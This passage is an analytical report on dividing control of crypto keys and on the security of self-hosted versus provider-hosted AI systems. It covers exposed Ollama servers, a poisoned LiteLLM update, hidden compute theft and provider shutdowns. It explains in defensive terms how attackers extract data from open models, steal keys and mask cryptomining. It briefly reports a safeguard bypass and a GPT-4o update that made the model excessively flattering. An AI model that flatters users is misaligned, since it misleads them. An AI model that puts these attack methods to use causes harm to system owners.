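Backups protect a single private key against loss but give thieves more copies to find. Dividing control, so that spending a coin takes several keys or people, can reduce the risk of both loss and theft. The gain is large if the keys fail independently, but in three well-documented failures a single flaw or break-in defeated the whole arrangement.

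### Several signatures, or one signature from several pieces

Suppose Maria sets up a two-of-three multi-signature wallet. Each of three devices generates its own private key, and her wallet software creates an address that requires signatures from any two of those keys for each payment. To spend, she drafts the payment, signs it on one device, then transfers it to another and signs again. The network checks both signatures before accepting the payment. If she loses one device, she can still pay with the other two, and a thief who gets only one device can't spend anything.

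Bitcoin's own rules can require approval from several keys. On Ethereum, a multi-signature wallet is usually a smart contract, a small program on the ledger that holds the coins and counts the approvals. The owner depends on that program's code as well as the keys.

A threshold signature divides a single key instead. The method goes back to a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, which, as Threshold Network's *No Single Point of Failure* explains, showed how to split a secret so that any k pieces rebuild it and k − 1 pieces reveal nothing. For two of three, a straight line is enough. Say the secret is 7. Draw a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, so that it passes through 10, 13 and 16, and give each of those points to a different person. Any two people can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One person alone has a single point, and a line through it could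 start anywhere. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.)

In a threshold signature, each device uses its share of the secret to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one without the holders ever reassembling the secret. According to *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), the result is interchangeable with an ordinary signature. The method therefore works even on networks that have no multi-signature rule.

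In a draft internet standard, Hallam-Baker treats multi-signatures and threshold signatures as points on a continuum, and notes that multi-signatures are simple to create and give more information to whoever checks them. That information can help after a theft. When thieves robbed the game network Ronin in 2022, its operators could match the signatures on the false withdrawals to five particular signers. A threshold signature that looks like an ordinary single signature wouldn't normally allow this. Threshold software is also more complicated and less settled. The American standards agency NIST is still collecting reference designs and scheduled 24 preview talks on them for the autumn of 2026.

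### Lost, leaked or stolen

Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, uses a model to determine how many keys an owner should have and how many a payment should require. Each key is in one of four states: safe (available only to the owner), lost (available to nobody), leaked (available to both the owner and a thief), or stolen (available only to the thief). The wallet fails if the owner has too few keys to spend or if the thief has enough. Schneier, in *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, points out that the same four states describe any key or account.

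Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 2% chance of being stolen, independently of the other keys. The table applies Eyal's rules to four arrangements.

| Keys needed to spend | Thief can spend | Nobody can spend | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only key | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Either of two | 4% | 0.25% | 4.2% |
| Both of two | 0.04% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

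Requiring two keys makes theft harder, but the owner is locked out if either key is lost. Letting either key work alone reduces the risk of lockout but gives a thief two chances to get a working key.

A two-of-three wallet is less likely than a single-key wallet to fail through either loss or theft. The chance of losing at least two keys is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.73%. The chance of having at least two stolen is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. There is also a 0.56% chance that the owner loses one key, a thief takes another and the third stays safe, which leaves neither with the two keys needed. The total chance of failure is 1.4%, a fifth of that with a single key. If the thief only copied keys, the owner would still have two in that mixed case, and the total would be 0.84%.

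Eyal found that requiring any two of three keys is the best three-key arrangement in a wide range of settings, which supports what many wallet makers already recommend. But adding keys doesn't always help. If each key has a 1% chance of loss, of leaking and of theft, a single key fails 3% of the time. Adding a second key raises that to about 4%, whether the wallet requires both keys or just one. And if theft is the only danger, four keys are no better than three. Once a thief has two of the four, the thief can spend if the wallet requires two keys, and the owner is locked out if it requires three.

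Using more keys can improve security more than protecting each key better. Eyal calculates that seven keys with a 3% chance of loss each are about ten times safer than three keys with a 1% chance, if every key also has a 1% chance of theft. A company can therefore use more keys to compensate for executives who don't protect theirs perfectly. The best rule can also give one key more power than the others. With four keys and small risks, it is often best to let one special key work with any one of the others, and to require all three of the others if the special key is missing.

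Nobody has good data on how often people lose or leak keys, as Eyal acknowledges, so an owner has to guess the model's inputs. The model also assumes that keys fail independently. Eyal leaves shared causes of failure to future work and gives two examples: an owner who keeps two keys in the same place, and two employees who turn dishonest together.

### A 1% chance of losing every key at once

Extra keys, like extra holders, help less when a single cause can defeat them all. If the odds for each key stay the same but there is also a 1% chance of such an event, such as a flaw in the software that created the keys, the chance that all of them fail is at least 1%, however many there are.

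| Keys needed to spend | Failure, independent keys | Failure with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 7% | 7.9% |
| Two of three | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Three of five | 0.31% | 1.3% |
| Four of seven | 0.07% | 1.07% |

The last column can't fall below 1%, and in the four-of-seven setup, the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk. If the shared cause lets a thief in, it raises the risk of theft in the two-of-three setup from 0.12% to about 1.1%, so it already accounts for most of the risk there. An owner then gains far more by removing the shared cause than by buying another device.

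### Ronin: five signers within reach of one company

Ronin served players of the online game Axie Infinity and kept their coins in a bridge, which locks coins on one blockchain so that people can use matching ones on another. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars, together worth more than $600 million.

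Ronin's *Back to Building* describes how the thieves got five signatures. They deceived an employee of Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, and used that employee's access to get into its systems. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so the thieves needed one more. Axie DAO, a community organization that ran another validator, had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to help with a rush of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the thieves used it three months later.

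An attacker had to compromise five signers, but could reach all five through one company's network. No one noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the threshold was low because some validators had fallen behind or got stuck, and requiring more signatures would have held up withdrawals. Sky Mavis raised the number to eight after the theft. If each validator were down 5% of the time, independently, a five-of-nine rule would stall about once in 30,000 attempts, and an eight-of-nine rule about 7% of the time. A stall is less serious than a lost key because it ends when the machines recover, but a business that has to pay customers all day will still be tempted to lower the threshold.

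Sky Mavis called the small number of validators the root cause and set a long-term target of more than 100. The next case suggests that this diagnosis was incomplete.

### Chainflip: 150 validators and one library

Chainflip, which lets people swap coins between blockchains, had 150 validators, each with a share of a threshold key. Signing took 100 of them, and the network replaced the key every three days, according to White, who chronicles crypto failures. If break-ins were independent, even an attacker with a 50% chance of getting into each validator would have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting into at least 100.

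On November 21, 2026, somebody emptied Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults of about $12.6 million, using valid signatures that the network had never requested. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation, parts of which the company hasn't confirmed. The attacker had registered as a candidate validator the day before, with the minimum deposit. The candidate never joined the active group, but active validators accepted connections from it because newcomers have to communicate with them before joining. The validator software used another developer's networking library, which had a memory-safety flaw, a kind of bug that can let a specially built message take over the program that reads it. The attacker apparently used the flaw to run code on the validators' machines and copy their key shares.

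If that account is right, the attacker could reuse one method instead of finding 100 different ones, and each extra validator added a little more work. Replacing the key every three days didn't help either, since the first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker registered.

Chainflip's monitoring posted a warning eight minutes after the first theft. But the monitor was still being tested and had raised false alarms, so it wasn't set up to wake an engineer, and 52 minutes passed before a team member raised the alarm. New keys were active by 08:22, but Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* reports that the attacker took the last 10.5 bitcoins three hours later, because the old key still controlled them.

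### Parity: the owners kept every key and still lost the coins

Parity Technologies' free multi-signature wallet for Ethereum failed twice in 2017. In July, a thief found that anyone could call a function meant only for setting up a wallet. Calling it made the caller the new owner, however many signatures the old owners had required. The thief took about $30 million from three wallets, according to Hacking Distributed's *Parity's Wallet Bug is not Alone* (2017).

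The next day, Parity published a repaired version that stopped strangers from running the set-up function on a wallet that already had owners. OpenZeppelin, a company that reviews such programs, explained at the time that each customer's wallet was a small program that passed its instructions to one shared library on the ledger, which saved on fees. But the library was itself a program on the ledger, and it had no owner because Parity had never run the set-up function on it.

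In November, a user called devops199 ran the set-up function, became the owner of Parity's library and triggered its self-destruct command. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote in the GitHub issue *anyone can kill your contract*. More than 500 wallets, holding over $150 million in ether, could no longer send anything. According to a law firm's analysis (Proskauer, 2017), someone had recommended in August that Parity run the function, but Parity hadn't done so.

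All the keys were safe in Eyal's sense, since the owners still had them and no thief did. But the program that counted the signatures was gone, a failure his model leaves out. Only a change to Ethereum's rules that most of the network accepted could have recovered the coins, and the network never made one. The Daily Hodl (2025) still listed one foundation's 306,276 ether among the coins lost forever.

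### What has to be separate

Dividing control can still help. In the arithmetic above, requiring two of three keys is safer than relying on one, even with the shared cause included, and these cases can't show how often it works because failed thefts rarely make the news. But the cases show that the number of keys is a poor measure of safety, and a better one is the smallest number of separate break-ins or mistakes that would defeat the arrangement. For Ronin, Chainflip and Parity, that number was close to one. The same measure suits anything that several people guard together, including a model's weights.

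The easiest way to keep keys independent is to generate them on different types of device. An owner who generated all three keys on flawed Coldcards had three guessable keys. If only one key had come from a flawed Coldcard, a thief who guessed it would still have needed another. The devices should also be kept in different buildings, each with a copy of the wallet's set-up file, because on Bitcoin two private keys may not be enough to spend if the owner has no record of the third public key.

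Separate software is more expensive, and its benefit depends on how the validators are divided among the programs. Suppose Chainflip's validators had been split evenly between two independently written programs. A flaw in one would have exposed 75 shares, too few to steal anything, but a crash in one would have left only 75 validators working, too few to pay anyone. Three programs with 50 validators each would have avoided both problems, since a flaw in one would have exposed only 50 shares and a crash in one would have left 100 validators working. But few projects can afford to write the same program three times, and the protection could still fail if the versions shared a vulnerable library.

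Approvers are the hardest to keep independent. If two people each catch 90% of false requests through independent checks, only 1 in 100 gets past both, but that advantage disappears if they rely on the same false screen, as Bybit's approvers did. Each approver needs to learn the amount and destination directly from the person who wants the payment, then compare them with what their own device is about to sign. A thief can also get past both approvers by taking over an administrator account that can reset theirs. Temporary permission to act for an approver, like the one at Ronin, should have an end date from the start.

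## How secure are self-hosted AI systems today?

Researchers using several counting methods have found thousands of self-hosted AI systems open to anyone on the internet without a password. Most of these systems run small models for individuals or small operators, so the counts are weak evidence about how secure a frontier-class model would be at a well-funded organization. The evidence about companies is more limited, but it suggests that a competent team can avoid leaving systems without passwords, while flaws in widely shared software still affect well-funded companies.

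### One setting makes a private model public

Most of the counts concern Ollama, a free program that downloads a model with public weights and runs it as a server that other programs can query. According to Ollama's documentation, the server listens by default only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so other computers can't reach it.

Suppose a developer runs a model with Ollama on a powerful office desktop and wants to use it from her laptop. She sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes the server accept connections from every network the machine is on. If the desktop is behind an office firewall, only her colleagues can reach it. The setup would look the same to her on a rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall, but there anyone on the internet could use the model, because Ollama has no login of its own.

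The largest study of such servers is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, which maps the internet by scanning public addresses. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 computers in 130 countries running an Ollama server that outsiders could reach. Many were reachable only briefly, and 36% were observed only once. About 23,000 of them, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all observations. These would be the most useful to an attacker, who needs a machine that stays reachable.

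A single-day count is much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025, more than half of them on one Amazon network. Most of the Amazon machines offered at least 49 services, which ordinary servers rarely do. Censys concluded that many were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to watch attackers. Excluding the suspicious hosts left about 10,600, and only about 1,500 of those answered a test question.

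The two counts are compatible, because machines come and go over 293 days and one computer may count as several if its home connection's address changes. The decoys are more of a problem because they stay on all the time. Unless SentinelLABS removed them, which it doesn't describe doing, they could make up a good part of the 23,000 persistent hosts.

For *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr, of the security company Intruder, searched for AI servers starting from web addresses that contained terms like "ai" or "llm". He sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied without requiring a login. He compares this with the 18% that Cisco found in September 2025 and thinks the problem is getting worse. That may be true, but the samples differ too much to show it. Censys's figures for the same month work out to about 14%.

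The same scan covered other self-hosted AI programs, and the differences between them are larger than any change over time.

| Program | Use | Found on the internet | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | over 5,200 | 1,652 (31%) |
| Langflow | Building AI agents | over 300 | 25 (8%) |
| Flowise | Building AI agents | over 2,650 | 92 (3%) |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | over 12,000 | 24 (0.2%) |

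Open WebUI normally makes the first visitor create an account, while Ollama users who want a login have to put another program in front of it. Many people use the two together, so these defaults probably explain most of the gap, rather than one group being 150 times as careful as the other.

### What a stranger can do with an open server

The simplest abuse is to use the model for free, for instance to write spam in bulk, while the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. Marr also found 518 models that were really connections to well-known frontier models, many of them paid services from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A stranger who used one of those could run up the owner's bill.

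A stranger may also be able to copy the model, as Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* warns. Copying public weights does no harm, but it would be a real loss if a company had trained the model further on its own files.

Some owners connect a model to their documents so that it can look things up before answering. SentinelLABS points out that an intruder then doesn't need to break into a file server. They can ask the model to "summarize the project roadmap" and will probably get the summary.

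SentinelLABS is most worried about tools, which let a model run code or operate other software. Just over 48% of the hosts advertised this ability. That figure is better read as an upper limit on the share of these servers that could take actions for a stranger, because Ollama's label means only that the model can write a request to use a tool. A separate program usually carries out the request, and the label doesn't show whether the owner has connected one, so the true share could be far lower.

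### Scattered owners, uniform software

No single company could switch these servers off or repair them. One method of sorting placed 56% on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers. Another placed 32% on telecom and home networks and 32% on the networks of the biggest cloud companies. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the servers, which makes it hard to warn whoever is responsible.

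These scattered machines ran much the same software. The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 model families ranked first, second and third by every measure the researchers tried. 48% of hosts had a model in the compressed format Q4_K_M, which stores most of a model's weights in about four bits each. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how such models process text could affect a large part of the network at once. That would be a correlated failure like Coldcard's.

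The risk comes from the program that reads the files, not from their common format. Every system in the sample uses the same program, Ollama, because the researchers looked only for it.

In May 2026 a flaw of roughly this kind became public. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that a doctored model file could make Ollama read past the end of the file into other parts of the computer's memory. An attacker could then collect whatever was there, such as employees' questions, contracts they had asked the model to review, or access keys for other systems. The attack needed no password. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 servers were at risk, far above the other estimates, but doesn't explain how it counted them.

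Cyera also writes that Ollama listens on all networks by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation. Cyera may have meant the ready-made package for Docker, a popular way to install server software. That package comes set to listen on all networks. This matters for a company because an engineer who installs the package may never decide who can connect.

Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the entry in the public catalog of software flaws. On May 4, the day before Cyera's announcement, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks that used the flaw, but attack code is now public, according to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Macs and Windows machines. On Linux, which most servers use, somebody has to run the installation script again, so forgotten test servers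 will stay unpatched.

Updating also can't undo earlier leaks. Cyera advises anyone whose server was reachable from the internet to replace every key and password that might have been in its memory. Coldcard owners had a similar problem, because the corrected software didn't replace their old, guessable seeds.

### Very few of these servers run anything large

About 87% of the models Censys found running took up 10 gigabytes or less, which fits on a good gaming PC. Only 0.07% were larger than 500 gigabytes, and Kimi K3 is about three times that size. The most common models in the SentinelLABS study had 8 to 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has at least 200 times as many.

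An organization that pays over half a million dollars a year for the hardware employs people to run it, and a firewall is one of the first things they'll set up. The organization will also probably use a program built for large clusters, such as vLLM, which a scan for Ollama wouldn't find.

Scans also find only the machines that outsiders can reach, a limit that applies to servers of any size. Nobody knows how many Ollama servers there are in total. If there are two million, the 10,600 in the one-day count are about 0.5% of them. If there are 50,000, they are 21%. The scans show that many owners leave their servers exposed, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a given owner is to do so.

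### Do companies make the same mistakes?

There seems to be no public count of break-ins at organizations that run frontier-class models on their own machines. Few organizations run models this way, and those that suffer a break-in have little reason to describe their set-up. The closest evidence comes from security companies that look after corporate cloud systems.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that 90% of cloud environments (roughly, one organization's rented machines and accounts) run some self-hosted AI software, and 63% run self-hosted models. Most of these environments belong to businesses rather than hobbyists, but many still leave systems open to outsiders. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes hundreds of environments where connectors, which link AI agents to other software, accepted requests from anyone. Over a third of these connectors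 returned real data to a stranger, and one returned a named person's retirement-account balance.

A budget and a security supplier don't reliably prevent even the most basic mistakes. A large company may secure its model cluster well but still expose the documents the cluster was supposed to protect through a connector that another team set up for a demonstration.

Wiz found that attacks on AI infrastructure roughly doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, though it describes the volume as still relatively low. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and its figures come from systems it monitors, whose owners probably notice more attacks than most owners do.

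### LiteLLM: four incidents in six months

The program with the worst record was LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to the right AI model, whether that model is on the company's own machines or at a provider such as OpenAI. This is convenient because the applications need only one connection. But the gateway holds the access keys for everything behind it, so a thief who gets into it may not need to break into anything else.

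Wiz found LiteLLM in over a third of the cloud environments it monitors. The program had four security incidents in the first half of 2026. Three were flaws in its own code, and attackers exploited at least one of them.

The fourth was a poisoned update, and it's the most worrying for a careful company. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe the attack in *Security Townhall Updates*. Before each release, their automated build system downloaded and ran a security scanner called Trivy without requiring a version they had checked. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and because it ran in the same environment that stored the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, they could take those passwords. On March 24 the attackers used them to publish two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from whoever installed them.

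A company that keeps its servers off the public internet is safe from most of the attacks described so far. But a firewall doesn't help against a poisoned update, because the company downloads it on purpose. Blocking the server's outgoing connections would have helped, since the stolen keys had to leave through one.

It isn't clear how long the poisoned versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff put it at about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organizations, gives times almost exactly three hours apart. The program is typically downloaded millions of times a day. At two million a day, there would be about 56,000 downloads in 40 minutes and about 250,000 in three hours, though many of those would have been older, clean versions.

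One victim was Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It told Fortune it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta paused its work with the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

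Mercor is closer to the well-funded organization we're interested in than any hobbyist with a server. But the case is evidence about the software around a model more than about self-hosting itself, because companies that only use hosted models also run LiteLLM and installed the same poisoned update. An organization that moves from a hosted model to its own machines will probably keep that software and add more, including the program that runs the model.

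### Update at once, or wait a day?

Wiz suggests that companies wait 24 hours before installing any new release, because researchers usually spot a poisoned one within that time. Waiting would have protected them on March 24, whichever account of the timing is right.

Waiting to install fixes leaves known flaws open. The security company Zenity Labs ran decoys that looked like corporate AI systems and recorded hundreds of attempts to exploit a serious LiteLLM flaw on the day the fix came out, according to Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026). Attackers can read a fix and work out what it repairs.

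A company can't follow both pieces of advice with a single rule. It can wait a day before installing ordinary releases and make an exception for urgent fixes, but then somebody has to read every release notice and decide whether it is urgent. If a firewall makes the gateway unreachable from outside, the company can usually wait safely, which gives it more time to make that decision.

Customers of a hosted model leave some of the patching to the provider. How much depends on how many tools they have built around the model. Marr's team examined one AI tool, which Marr doesn't name, and found that over 90% of installations had serious known flaws. When the team checked again a week later, someone had found a new flaw overnight, and none of the installations had the fix. This is only one tool, but it gives an idea of how often systems need patching.

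### Stolen computing time

Intruders often want the hardware more than the data. Wiz describes several cases from the first half of 2026 in which attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on companies' model-serving machines. One program displayed a fake message about a training job so that an engineer who noticed the chips were busy would assume a colleague was using them.

Others sell access to the model itself. Researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on their decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the criminals behind one campaign divided the work. Some searched for open AI servers, and the operation then checked that the access worked and made money from it. Because decoys only record attempts, these figures show how quickly attackers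 find an unprotected server but not how many owners lost anything.

Stolen computing can be worth a lot on systems that run frontier AI models. Taking all of Hyperstack's $64-an-hour cluster for a month would be worth about $46,000, but employees would complain within the hour. An intruder who took a tenth of it would use about $4,600 worth of computing in a month, and the owner might blame the slowdown on a busy period.

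Theft of computing time has no close equivalent in self-custody. It shows up only as a slower model or a larger bill, so it is harder to notice than a stolen coin, which the owner can see is missing from the ledger. But the owner can stop the loss by removing the intruder.

### SharePoint: one product, in-house and hosted

None of this shows whether a hosted system would have been safer. Answering that would take a comparison of self-hosted and hosted versions of the same product facing the same attackers. Microsoft's SharePoint came close to providing one in July 2025. Organizations use SharePoint to store and share documents, either on their own servers or through SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs.

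In July 2025, Microsoft released an update for two flaws in the in-house version of SharePoint, but the update only partly fixed the problem. Attackers could still take over a server without a password. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) dates the first confirmed wave of attacks to July 17. Some of the attacking groups were based in China, and one of those used the flaws to install ransomware, which locks up files until the owner pays, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025).

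Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) says that the flaws didn't affect SharePoint Online, so its customers didn't need to do anything. Owners of in-house servers had to install a second round of updates. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told owners who couldn't turn on a particular protection to disconnect their public-facing servers until a fix arrived.

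Most in-house SharePoint servers escaped the July 2025 attacks. Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) reports that the company scanned over 27,000 of them between July 18 and July 23 and confirmed break-ins on 396, or about 1.5%, at 145 organizations in 41 countries. The true share is probably higher, because a scan from outside misses some break-ins and the attacks continued after it ended. Governments accounted for 30% of the confirmed infections, so the attackers were choosing their victims, and the average offers little reassurance to an organization with valuable secrets.

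The episode clearly favors hosting, but whether other hosted products share the advantage depends on the reason for it. If Microsoft's hosted version had the same flaws and its engineers fixed them first, other hosted products should benefit in the same way. If the hosted version used different code, its customers were lucky, and the next flaw could be in the hosted version. Either way, organizations that ran their own servers were still open to attack after promptly installing the first update. They could decide when to install a fix, but they couldn't write a better one.

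I expect a self-hosted AI system to be harder to keep secure than an in-house SharePoint server. SharePoint comes from a single supplier with a long-established routine for security updates. An AI system combines a model, a program to run it, a gateway and connectors, often from different projects, some of which are only a few years old.

### When the hosted side fails

Hosting companies emphasize cases like SharePoint. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* finds that attackers increasingly get in through software that customers manage themselves, while Google's own infrastructure "remains secure". This fits the other evidence, but Google has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells hosted services.

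Attackers also steal from hosted AI services. Wiz reports that an extortion gang it calls JINX-0163 broke into a cloud-hosted AI development platform, in one of the most severe incidents Wiz attributes to the gang. The gang started with a single service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, and used it to reach several of the company's projects and steal thousands of secrets, including customers' credentials.

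A customer of that platform could have installed every update on time and still lost its keys. It also couldn't see how much one of the platform's service accounts could access. In the SharePoint attacks, the same method worked on every server, but intruders had to break into each one separately, and an owner who disconnected a server in time was safe. On the hosted platform, one break-in exposed many customers at once, and none of them could have taken the platform offline.

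## What can go wrong when an outside company runs or supplies the model?

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest and strongest models for every customer because the US government had ordered it to restrict them. This is probably the closest AI has come to an exchange freezing withdrawals. In October the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt, which is the nearest parallel to an exchange collapse. Both cases support the argument for self-hosting, but the customers lost much less than FTX or Celsius customers did.

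### Nineteen days without the newest models

A US government order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no way to apply that rule at the time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. The government's letter didn't describe the threat in any detail. Anthropic believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

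Access began to return on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, deal with security problems early and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Even Blockchain Commons, which treats the episode as proof that people should own their models, calls the immediate disruption minor. The two models were only days old, and Anthropic's other models kept running. The disruption would have been worse for a company that had relied on Fable for a year. Foreign customers have more reason to worry than American ones, because the order targeted them. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, a hospital in Germany would have lost access while one in Ohio kept it.

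An organization running public weights on its own machines would have been unaffected. Licensed weights might have kept working on a machine without an internet connection, but a foreign customer who went on using them could have been breaking the law. A government can also still restrict an organization that has its own private weights. Anthropic held the private weights in this case and had to lock out some of its own staff.

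### Customers a provider turns away

Providers also cut off customers for their own reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding start-up Windsurf less than five days' notice before withdrawing most of its direct access to Claude models. At the time, Anthropic's rival OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever those companies operate.

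Some models are never generally available. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone in June 2026 but restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Self-hosting doesn't solve this, because nobody can download Mythos. An organization that Anthropic turns away can run the best models with public weights instead, but those are furthest behind in computer security, Mythos's strongest area.

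### Models that change, disappear or stop working

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, an older model many users were attached to. After users complained, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

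For a business, a silent change to a model can be worse than its retirement because the change may go unnoticed. A bank might test a model on a thousand loan questions, only for the updated version to answer some of them differently. *You're Not Outsourcing Infrastructure. You're Outsourcing Capability*, an essay on dependence on AI providers, points out that contracts can guarantee a fixed version, but only an owner can make a change impossible. The essay also acknowledges that a frozen model falls behind as competitors move on to better ones.

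Outages are more common but usually shorter. In June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and ChatGPT worked poorly or not at all for more than ten hours. Self-hosted systems go down too, but their owners rarely publish the details, so there is no good way to compare outage rates. A provider's outage affects all its customers at once, but the provider has a large team to fix it, while an organization running its own model may have one engineer on call.

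### Records on somebody else's machines

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek's mistake exposed users of a popular service, whereas similar mistakes by thousands of Ollama server owners exposed one server each.

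Courts can also demand a provider's records. According to the essay on dependence, a court ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. The people who wrote those messages had nothing to do with the dispute. A company that runs its own model can still be forced to produce records in its own lawsuits, but it won't have its logs handed over in a lawsuit against a provider.

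The essay overstates the importance of a second ruling, from February 2026. A judge found that 31 documents a defendant had created with a commercial AI tool, then sent to defense lawyers, were not legally privileged. One reason was that an AI tool isn't a lawyer, which is also true of a model a company runs itself.

### Character.AI: a bankruptcy over conversations

Character.AI, which lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and set out to sell or license nearly everything it had (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). State attorneys general say that its data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). Families had sued the company over harm to children,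 including suicides. In a later article, Harrison Dupré attributes the failure to legal fees and to running costs that exceeded the company's income.

The main dispute was over who could have the users' conversations, many of which were extremely private. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

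American bankruptcy law gives more weight to the company's privacy policy. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the policy in force on the filing date applies. If that policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders, a sale that breaks it needs a hearing and a report from an independent privacy ombudsman. This restriction doesn't apply if the policy allows such transfers. Character.AI had updated its policy on July 1, while looking for a buyer, and argued that the policy allowed the sale.

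The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "opaque" and asked for an ombudsman and the policy's earlier versions. Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C., supported the request. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. A week later, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set. Celsius's customers had been in a similar position, because who owned their coins depended on terms of use that few of them had probably read closely.

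Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, without the app or any user data. On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the opening bidder for the app and its data. The bidder was one day old and had offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the backer's identity secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale.

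Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. Character.ai values the winning bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Cash makes up $24.7 million of that, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer is to receive the brand, the website and apps, the AI models, and users' accounts and chat histories. Disney is to get its license. The court still has to approve both deals, at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

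The buyer won't receive the accounts of users under 18 or the data in them. That protects only the children the company can identify, so the buyer could still receive the chats of a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date.

Users would keep their accounts under this plan, whereas FTX and Celsius froze withdrawals. An exchange that can't pay everyone has a reason to block withdrawals, since each coin one customer takes out leaves less for the rest, but a bankrupt chatbot company wants its users to stay because an active service is worth more to a buyer. That only helps if there is a buyer, and without one the platform would have shut down. Character.AI is also a single consumer app, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence of how a supplier to hospitals or banks would fail.

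### What a customer loses, and how fast they can switch

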